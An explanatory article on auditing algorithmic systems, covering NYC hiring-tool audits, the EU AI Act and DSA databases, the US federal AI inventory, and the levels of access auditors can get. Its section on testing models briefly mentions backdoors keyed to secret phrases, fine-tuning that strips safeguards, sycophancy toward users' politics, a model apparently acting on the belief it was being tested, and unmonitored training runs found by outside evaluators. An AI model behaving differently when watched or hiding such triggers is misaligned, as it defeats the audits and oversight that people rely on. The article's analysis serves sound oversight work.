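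Employers don't have to send a copy to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department keeps no public collection of audits either, so anyone comparing them has to search one website at a time.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

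Suppose two employers use the same software to score CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and references 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30%, and the interview and references 35% each, so it doesn't. An outsider can't see the weights, and so can't tell which employer needs an audit.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main result in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women, the calculation is:

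- Men: 50 / 100 = 50%, so the impact ratio is 50 / 50 = 1.00
- Women: 42 / 100 = 42%, so the impact ratio is 42 / 50 = 0.84

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though it might then face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

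Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The audit leaves them out of the ratios and reports only how many there were. Suppose another 20 women applied in the example without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, counting them would lower the selection rate for women to 42 / 120, or 35%, and the ratio to 0.70. If the tool advanced them all, counting them would raise the rate for women to 62 / 120, or about 52%. Women would then be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1.00, and the ratio for men would be 0.97.

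Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this test to the audits that employers and software vendors had published. In 70% of cases, the ratio could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

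For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews the top 20 and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25. Readers can't detect this from the posted summary because it doesn't include the scores.

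Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In the City of New York's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. When calculating ratios, auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading results, but it often leaves Native American or Pacific Islander applicants without a reported ratio.

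### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as if they were looking for work. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 391 employers, chosen mostly from those that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

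They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, the figures were 14 and 12. It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and some of them are perfectly legal:

| Why the students found nothing | Is it a violation? |
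|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| The employer decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it misapplied the rules |
| The employer doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| The employer is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| The employer has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| The employer notifies applicants by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
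| The employer posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An investigator can count the employers that complied but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If it covered 5% of the 391 employers, or about 20, 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of 92%, but if it covered half of them, the rate would be 9%.

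Asking employers didn't settle the matter. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, emailed them for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That is lawful, and the city might welcome it, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a violation.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A year of daily fines for not posting an audit would cost at most about $550,000, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. In a companion study, several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The published audits probably show better results than audits as a whole, though the study couldn't prove it.

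### Collecting 116 audits by hand

In a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers spent hundreds of hours between July 2023 and November 2024 looking through careers pages, privacy policies and audit firms' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Some audits disappeared during the search. Employers often overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They had to drop one report because it vanished before they had saved it properly. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024. An employer must renew its audit every year unless it stops using the tool, so a missing successor is as hard to interpret as a missing first audit.

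The reports came as PDFs, slides and web pages, and the researchers had to copy some tables by hand. Most reports lacked details that an auditor would need. The legally required date when the employer began using the tool was missing for 86% of the audits, and the job was missing for 62%. Some employers posted identical results, apparently because they used the same vendor's tool and the auditor had pooled their data. The city allows pooling, but readers then often can't tell whether an audit includes any of the employer's own applicants.

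A few audits used invented test data. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results contained no information about the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios out of 386. These results are easier to reconcile than they look because a full audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single one below 0.8 puts it among the 53%.

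Their main recommendations would turn the postings into a register. Employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency in a machine-readable format, with an identifier and version number for the tool. The agency would publish all the audits and keep the old ones. This would solve most of the problems of searching and copying, but not null compliance, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply would still be missing from the register.

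### The state comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

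The comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem in them, but the staff found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and the posting of results (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

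The department had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published an audit, so neither check could find an employer that had illegally failed to publish one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, because a department that waits for complaints and loses most of the calls will see little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

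That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, with more staff and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. A subpoena for the weights an employer gives each hiring factor would show whether the law applies, which searching websites cannot do.

### The EU's central database

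The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for certain sensitive purposes, including screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and deciding on public benefits. Article 49 requires the provider of such a system to enter it in a database run by the European Commission before it goes on the market. Public authorities that use one must register too, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Private companies that only use a system don't have to register.

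Annex VIII lists what providers must enter. An auditor could use the fields to answer questions like these:

| Field | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | How many high-risk systems does this company offer? |
| Trade name and a reference for tracing the system | Is this the system named in a complaint? |
| Intended purpose | Which systems screen job applicants? |
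| Data, inputs and operating logic, in brief | Which of them analyse video interviews? |
| Status | Which systems have providers withdrawn or recalled? |
| Member states | Which systems are available in Portugal? |
| Certificate, if an outside body issued one | Which certificates expire this year? |

Providers also attach a declaration that the system meets the law's requirements. For most systems, they attach the instructions for use as well. Public authorities link their entry to the provider's and summarise their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. An auditor could follow these links to list every public body that has registered its use of a particular system.

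Article 71 states that the public information should be easy to navigate and machine-readable. It doesn't mention an API or a bulk download, so the Commission could comply with a search page that releases one record at a time. Some of the contents will also be hard for software to use, because under Annex VIII providers describe the purpose and operating logic in prose and submit a scanned copy of the certificate. One provider may write "recruitment" and another "talent matching", so auditors will need to try several search terms unless the Commission adds fixed categories.

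Providers and authorities register AI systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, including biometric systems, in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even those authorities see less than a public entry would show, because the secure entries omit the description of the data and logic, and public bodies leave out their impact assessments. Police forces have a reasonable case for hiding how a system works from people who might evade it, but a weaker case for hiding that it exists. Outsiders can't count the hidden entries unless the Commission publishes a total.

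Systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go in national registers instead. The Act also generally exempts systems put on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, but a hiring tool that private employers bought in 2026 might never appear in a register.

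The two designs would give an auditor of hiring software quite different information:

| Question | New York City | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Which hiring tools are on the market? | No list | Registered tools |
| Which employers use a given tool? | Those that post an audit naming it | Public authorities only |
| How do different groups of applicants fare? | Impact ratios | No field |
| Who claims an exemption? | Unknown | Providers that register the claim |

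### The dispute over systems judged not high-risk

A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the Act's list. It might argue that the software only does preparatory work before a person makes the decision. Under the original Article 49(2), the provider still had to register the system, and Annex VIII required it to name the exemption and summarise its reasons.

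In November 2025, the Commission proposed deleting this registration duty. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission argued that registration would be an excessive burden for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have had to assess the risk themselves.

Sixty organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter against the deletion. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was one of the signatories, and its *AI Omnibus* calls registration one of the Act's most important transparency safeguards. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's two data protection bodies also advised against the deletion, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust.

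Filing a single entry seems to add little work, since the provider has to document its assessment anyway and the form requires a summary. The burden would be greater for a company with dozens of minor tools. Public entries might also attract lawsuits or bad press, which could tempt providers to describe a tool's purpose so that it falls outside the list.

But the entry makes a missing record much easier for an auditor to interpret. Suppose a researcher finds a new tool on sale in the EU that ranks job applicants. If providers have to register exempt systems, the tool should be in the database however its provider judged the risk, so its absence is good evidence of a violation. Under the deletion, its absence could have meant either that the provider broke the law or that it lawfully claimed the exemption, which is the same ambiguity as null compliance in New York.

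The law firm A&O Shearman reported during the negotiations that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had both restored the registration duty. Their provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 included it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final amendments keep registration for these systems but simplify the form. How useful the simpler entries are will depend on whether providers still have to explain why they claim an exemption, because a national authority looking for doubtful exemptions would start with those explanations.

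The same amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems with a listed purpose from August 2026 to December 2027. The database therefore has little for auditors to query yet, and nobody knows how many providers will register.

### Querying the US federal inventory

US federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since a 2020 executive order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. GAO, Congress's audit office, checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Some inventories left out required fields, such as whether a system was still in development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

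The 2025 inventory is much larger, with more than 3,000 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, which means agencies must apply minimum risk management practices to them. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, or 48%, including a voice bot for its call centres and a tool that summarises clinical data (GovExec (2026)). Calculating that share from scattered web pages would have taken months of work.

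AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) warns that the field for high-impact status has four possible values, one of which is "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". An auditor counting high-impact systems has to match the exact value, because a search for any entry containing "high-impact" also returns the 110 systems with this "Presumed" value. That search gives a total of 555 instead of 445, an overcount of 25%.

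Those 110 entries are systems of a kind that the government presumes to be high-impact, but that the agencies decided were not. They resemble the exempt systems that the Commission wanted to leave out of the EU's database. Because the US inventory includes them, an auditor can calculate that agencies set aside the presumption for 110 of the 555 systems, or 20%, and can list the agencies that did so most often. To judge whether the agencies were right, the auditor would need their internal records.

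Comparisons between agencies are less reliable. FedScoop found that agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses, so the Department of Veterans Affairs may use more high-impact AI than other departments or may just report it more thoroughly. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Most of the roughly 40 agencies that FedScoop examined reported more uses than the year before, and NASA's list grew especially fast. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the overall increase probably reflected better reporting, more AI and the growth in NASA's list. Most of the listed uses were pilots or at earlier stages, so an auditor has to filter those out to see what agencies actually use.

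The largest known gap is ordinary commercial software. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), says that so many commercial products now contain AI that listing every use would not be feasible. Agencies only have to certify that they have such uses, unless a use is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the certification.

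OMB's reasoning is sensible, since few auditors would want a separate entry for every spelling checker. But as a result, the number of entries may not reflect how widely an agency uses AI. An off-the-shelf chatbot that 50,000 employees use for routine work might have no entry of its own, while a custom-built pilot with ten users would have one.

Agencies also fill in the inventory themselves, as New York City agencies do for the city's separate list of the algorithmic tools they use. The city documented a record number of tools in March 2026, but City & State (2026) reported in August that the state comptroller had pointed out that the list relies on self-reporting. A longer list may mean that agencies are using more AI or reporting more of what they use. An auditor could start to distinguish between these by comparing the list with the city's software contracts and asking about any AI product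 that the city paid for but no agency reported.

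## The EU database of content moderation decisions

The US inventory has more than 3,000 entries. Online platforms in the EU add roughly 21 million records a day to the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection of their decisions to remove or restrict what users post. Each record has fixed fields, including two on automation, so an auditor can count how often software found the post and how often it decided what to do with it.

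The Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the user a statement of reasons for each of these decisions. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission. The Commission has published these copies since 25 September 2023, according to its page *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports, which gave only totals covering periods of six months or more.

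In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is hard to interpret because Google Shopping dominates the database. It filed about 59% of all statements in the second half of 2025, and Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that nearly all of its statements concern product listings. An auditor interested in social media should therefore filter by platform first.

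### What platforms submit

The schema has 35 fields, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). These matter most for an audit of automated moderation:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| `automated_detection` | Yes or no |
| `automated_decision` | Fully, partially or not automated |
| `source_type` | The platform's own initiative, or one of three kinds of notice |
| `decision_ground` | Illegal, or against the platform's terms |
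| `category` | A fixed list that includes scams, self-harm and elections |
| `content_type` | One or more of text, image, video, audio, synthetic media, product, app and other |
| `content_date` and `application_date` | The day of posting and the day the decision took effect |
| `puid` | The platform's own identifier for the statement, never reused |

If software flags a video and a moderator then watches and removes it, the platform would presumably enter "yes" for automated detection and "not automated" for the decision.

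A platform registers with its national regulator, tests its submissions, and then files statements through an API or a web form. The API accepts up to 100 statements at a time and rejects any batch with a missing compulsory field or a value that isn't allowed. It doesn't detect false entries that use an allowed value, such as "not automated" under `automated_decision` when the decision was automated.

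The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the three values for automated decisions without defining them and refers platforms to a separate page for explanations. In one place, it still describes the field as accepting only "Yes" or "No".

Optional fields are harder to interpret. One lets a platform state whether content that broke its terms was also illegal. Of eight large social media platforms, only Snapchat used it systematically. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined 25 real statements, one per platform, and found that only five had "no" in this field. A blank could mean that the content was legal or that nobody checked.

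### Searching and downloading the records

Anyone can search the last six months of statements on the database's website, although the page displays only 10,000 results and exports 1,000. Researchers can also email the Commission for access to an API that accepts SQL. This query counts the largest platforms' decisions for July 2026 by level of automation:

```
SELECT platform_name, automated_decision, COUNT(*) AS decisions
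FROM statement_index
WHERE platform_vlop = true
  AND application_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND application_date <= '2026-07-31'
GROUP BY platform_name, automated_decision
```

The European Commission's Research API limits each query to 30 seconds and 1,000 rows, which is enough for totals. Auditors who want individual records can download daily files containing every statement and every field. Unlike X's ad repository, the database therefore lets outsiders list everything without knowing what to look for. The complete set is about four terabytes, but the Commission also provides free software and ready-made monthly totals.

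The daily files stay online for only 18 months, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission then moves them to internal storage and keeps only totals on its public dashboard, for five years. Under this policy, the files from the second half of 2025 will start to go offline in late December 2026.

Late filing can also distort a count. In the second half of 2025, TikTok typically filed a statement 17.6 days after the decision, and X typically took 30.9 days. The Commission's sample queries filter by the date the statement was received, which would put many of these decisions in the wrong month. The query above uses the decision date, but an auditor should still wait a few months before running it so that late statements are included.

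### Conflicts with the platforms' own reports

Platforms still publish transparency reports with totals for their moderation. The European Commission introduced a common machine-readable template for these reports and, on 1 July 2025, changed the database's categories to match. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this lets outsiders look for mismatches between the reports and the database at scale.

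Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight platforms. They compared 630 million statements from July to December 2025 with the first reports in the new format. The table shows how many actions each of five platforms took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms:

| Platform | In the database | In its report |
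|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

LinkedIn reported 27 times as many actions as it filed statements, and YouTube more than 170 times as many. One statement can cover several restrictions, so the totals don't have to match exactly, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. X has filed statements only about illegal content since the database opened, although the law also requires them for content that breaks a platform's terms.

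For actions that followed a formal notice of illegal content, Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements but reported only 2,961 actions. Part of the confusion may come from the rules, which don't clearly settle how to classify a user's complaint that a post breaks the platform's own terms, as Maynard points out in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*.

The conflicts between platforms' reports and their database statements about automation are older. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) audited 353 million statements from the first 100 days. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. They still marked none in late 2025, when Facebook reported a solely automated share of 87%.

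Such gaps make even a very large study hard to interpret. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections and found no meaningful change in reported moderation. The platforms may not have changed their moderation, or the structure of the database may have hidden the changes.

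Overlapping teams carried out most of these audits, so the audits aren't fully independent. But Maynard worked separately, using the Commission's monthly totals, and got almost identical database counts for Facebook, TikTok and Pinterest. The figures taken from the reports agree less closely. Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million own-initiative actions for Snapchat, while Maynard gives 11.3 million.

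### How the database records AI-generated content

A platform that removes a deepfake video can select both "video" and "synthetic media" as the content type. Since July 2025, it can also add an optional keyword for deepfakes in child sexual abuse material or for non-consensual deepfakes of women. An older keyword covers other non-consensual deepfakes. No keyword covers political deepfakes, so an auditor would have to search for synthetic media in the elections category.

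In the second half of 2025, X gave the content type "synthetic media" to almost all of its statements, about 218,000, while TikTok never used it in 169 million. A count of synthetic media based on these records would have been badly misleading, because it would have suggested that X removed little except AI-generated content and that TikTok removed none.

X also stated that it made nearly all of these decisions without automation and on the same day users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Human reviewers could handle about 1,200 decisions a day, but it is hard to believe that X almost never acted on a post from the day before. X may be entering the decision date in both date fields, though an outsider can't confirm that.

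Trujillo and colleagues want the database to identify AI-generated content separately from other content types. This would make AI-generated content easier to count if platforms filled in the new field correctly. The count still wouldn't show how common deepfakes are, because the database only includes content that platforms restricted.

### Why TikTok and Pinterest look so different

TikTok and Pinterest filed almost the same number of statements in the second half of 2025, but described their use of automation very differently. The table combines figures from Trujillo and colleagues and from Maynard:

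| | TikTok | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the database | 169.3 million | 169.1 million |
| Automated detection | 97% | 0.9% |
| Automated decision | 91% fully | 99% partially |
| Solely automated, according to its report | 85% | 99.4% |

In the database, TikTok looks far more automated than Pinterest. In the reports, Pinterest looks more automated than TikTok.

The companies may really moderate content differently. Much of the content on Pinterest is the same images, which users save repeatedly as "Pins". In its report for late 2023, Pinterest (2024) describes "hybrid" actions, in which an employee decides that a Pin breaks the rules and software then removes matching Pins. Pinterest deactivated 12.45 million Pins for adult content in that period, and it classed 12.44 million of them as hybrid, 10,912 as manual and 57 as automated.

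In the database, half of Pinterest's decisions from late 2025 concerned content more than about a year old, as one would expect if software removes old copies whenever an employee rejects an image.

TikTok describes a process with much less human involvement. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. This broadly agrees with TikTok's entries in the database, although all of these figures come from TikTok.

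But Pinterest's report also contradicts its own statements, which different definitions might explain but a real difference between the companies can't. Suppose an employee rejects one image and software removes 999 copies. Because a person made the original judgement, Pinterest could count all 1,000 removals as partially automated, for a fully automated share of 0%. Or it could count one manual removal and 999 fully automated ones, for a share of 99.9%. Pinterest may have used the first method in the database and something like the second in its report.

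The official template for the reports adds to the confusion because its column heading refers to measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", while its instructions refer to measures taken "solely using automated means". Facebook may have followed the heading, since it marked about 95% of its statements as automatically detected. That would make its report easier to reconcile with the database, which contains no fully automated Facebook decisions.

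Neither reading of Pinterest's 99.4% figure matches the database. If the figure refers to detection, it conflicts with the 0.9% in the database, and if it refers to the whole action, it conflicts with the 99% of actions that Pinterest marked as partially automated. The report covers about 16 million more actions than the database, far too few to account for either gap.

A reporting error is therefore also possible, especially in the detection field. Pinterest describes the copies in its hybrid process as "machine-identified", so "no" seems the wrong answer to whether automated tools detected them. However, that description dates from 2024, and Pinterest may have changed its process or definitions since.

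An auditor would need internal records from both companies to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pinterest relies more on human judgement | Pinterest's logs show an employee's decision behind each group of removals, and TikTok's usually don't |
| The companies define automation differently | Their written instructions give different values to the same sequence of steps |
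| One company made a mistake | Its entries in the database contradict its own instructions |

A regulator could draw 500 statements at random from each company and use the `puid` to request the matching logs. Its staff could then reclassify all 1,000 decisions under one definition and see how much of the gap remained. Most outsiders can't do this, because the database contains neither the logs nor the moderated content. The Commission directs researchers who need the content to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers apply for platforms' internal data.

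The Commission says it constantly monitors the database's quality and runs consistency checks. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication and defining automation more clearly. Automatic checks would catch simple mistakes, such as TikTok's use of the country code for Ireland instead of the language code for Irish, but clearer definitions would do more to make the automation figures comparable. Meta and X don't appear to have publicly explained the conflicts in their automation figures.

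Platforms published a second round of reports in the new format in August 2026, so auditors can check whether the contradictions have persisted. Auditors can find such contradictions because every platform fills in the same fields, but they can't resolve them by counting more statements. If Pinterest's software assigned the wrong value, it probably did so in nearly all of the company's 169 million statements.

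## What auditors need besides structured records

Pinterest's internal logs should show whether a person or a program decided to remove a given Pin, but only Pinterest has them. To check any record an organisation fills in about itself, auditors have to compare it with something the organisation doesn't control or can't quietly change.

| Evidence | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
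| The auditor's own sample | An ad library contains every ad | Anything that leaves no public trace |
| Access to the model | A model refuses a certain kind of request | How the developer trained it |
| Internal documents and staff | A hiring score counts for less than the interview | Whatever nobody wrote down or mentions |
| Raw platform data | An employee made a moderation decision | Whether the logs themselves are accurate |

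The auditor's own sample needs the least cooperation. Examples include Bouchaud's record of ads that X showed to 151 people in France and the AI videos that Indicator posted to see which platforms labelled them. A sample can be fairly small if the auditor only wants to know whether a database has a serious problem. If 1% of entries are false, checking 300 random entries will find at least one false entry 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one entry in 1,000 is false, the chance falls to 26%. Finding outside evidence for each of the 300 entries is the hard part.

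### Testing a model from outside

An auditor who wants to check a system card can start by questioning the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this isn't enough. They distinguish four main levels of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
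- **White-box:** the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

One argument against relying on black-box access is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from ordinary use, and gets no harmful answers. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. If the model handles 10 million such prompts a day, it could still give 10,000 harmful answers daily. The limit also doesn't apply to prompts that an attacker designs, or to a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

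With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards.

The paper also gives the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Without access to the model's internals, an auditor can compare its answers to self-described liberals and conservatives, but only on the questions asked. With access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, although the classifier might just be too weak. The paper acknowledges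 that these tools are imperfect.

Outside-the-box access probably matters most for checking disclosures. An auditor can't learn from questioning a model how many attempts a jailbreak test allowed, or which tests a company ran but left out of its system card. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Two outside researchers with deep access found that, when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. They couldn't have discovered this by questioning the public model. OpenAI has since started monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

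*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets auditors use the same method on any kind of model, repeat it easily, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That is too strong for current models, since Claude Mythos 5.2 often showed signs of acting on the belief that it was being tested. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, because the minimum for an informative audit can still be too little for a rigorous one.

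### Protecting the model during an audit

Giving auditors deeper access could let somebody steal the model. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards. A company could let auditors run their analyses through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. Finally, the company would need a way to challenge particular requests, because some combinations of results would allow a clever auditor to reconstruct the weights.

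A second safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in person. The third is legal and comes from financial auditing, where contracts restrict what auditors may do with a client's information and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board holds auditors to common standards.

The paper argues that these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level employees already pose. Employees may even be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. The argument is convincing for a small team in a secure room, but less so for an API open to hundreds of people. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which does this kind of evaluation and so benefits from deeper access.

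Deeper access also costs more, and auditors can check many claims without it. Anyone can talk to a chatbot to check whether it tells users that it is an AI. Checking a claim that the developer excluded medical records from the training data requires access to the data, and probably to the people who filtered it.

### Article 40 and platforms' internal data

For the largest platforms and search engines in the EU, researchers can get a regulator's help. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets eligible researchers, including those at nonprofits, request data that is already public on the platform. It also lets "vetted" researchers obtain internal data, such as moderation logs, in this way:

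1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of funding and a plan to protect the data.
2. The regulator checks that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections, or what platforms do about them.
3. The regulator in the platform's home country sends the platform a formal request.
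4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then suggest another way to provide the data.
5. The researcher studies the data and publishes the results free of charge.

A vetted researcher could use this procedure to request Pinterest's logs for a random sample of moderation decisions. The fourth step is especially useful because it requires a platform that objects to a request to protect trade secrets to offer an alternative. But journalists and commercial audit firms generally can't become vetted researchers, and Article 40 doesn't cover a developer that only sells access to its model.

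The early results mostly concern platforms that made access difficult. X was fined partly for obstructing access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures for requesting such data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The procedure for requesting internal data opened only at the end of that month. It has too many steps to help with a question that comes up two weeks before an election, so researchers need to apply long before they know exactly what they will want to study.

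### Legal risks for independent researchers

Researchers can collect data without waiting for platforms to provide it by scraping web pages, asking volunteers to share what they see, or creating test accounts. All three methods can break a platform's terms of use. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected the political ads that volunteers saw, including Edelson, who later co-authored the study of Facebook's political ad enforcement. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

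In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over research that relied partly on scraping. A federal judge dismissed the case the following March, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay lawyers for eight months, which a university department or a small newsroom might not be able to afford.

US criminal law is now less of a threat to auditors. In 2020, a federal court ruled that researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles would not commit a crime under the main US hacking law just by breaking the sites' terms. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close the accounts.

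A tester who sends harmful prompts to an AI model can look just like a malicious user. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do this research in good faith. Such a promise protects testers much less if the company alone decides what counts as good faith.

### The auditors that six US companies agreed to hire

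On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new term for AI). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

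The accord had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The auditors will assess whether safety controls work, which is different from checking what the company tells the public. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models without looking at the scores in its system card. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers Mascellino describes requires the company to publish their reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

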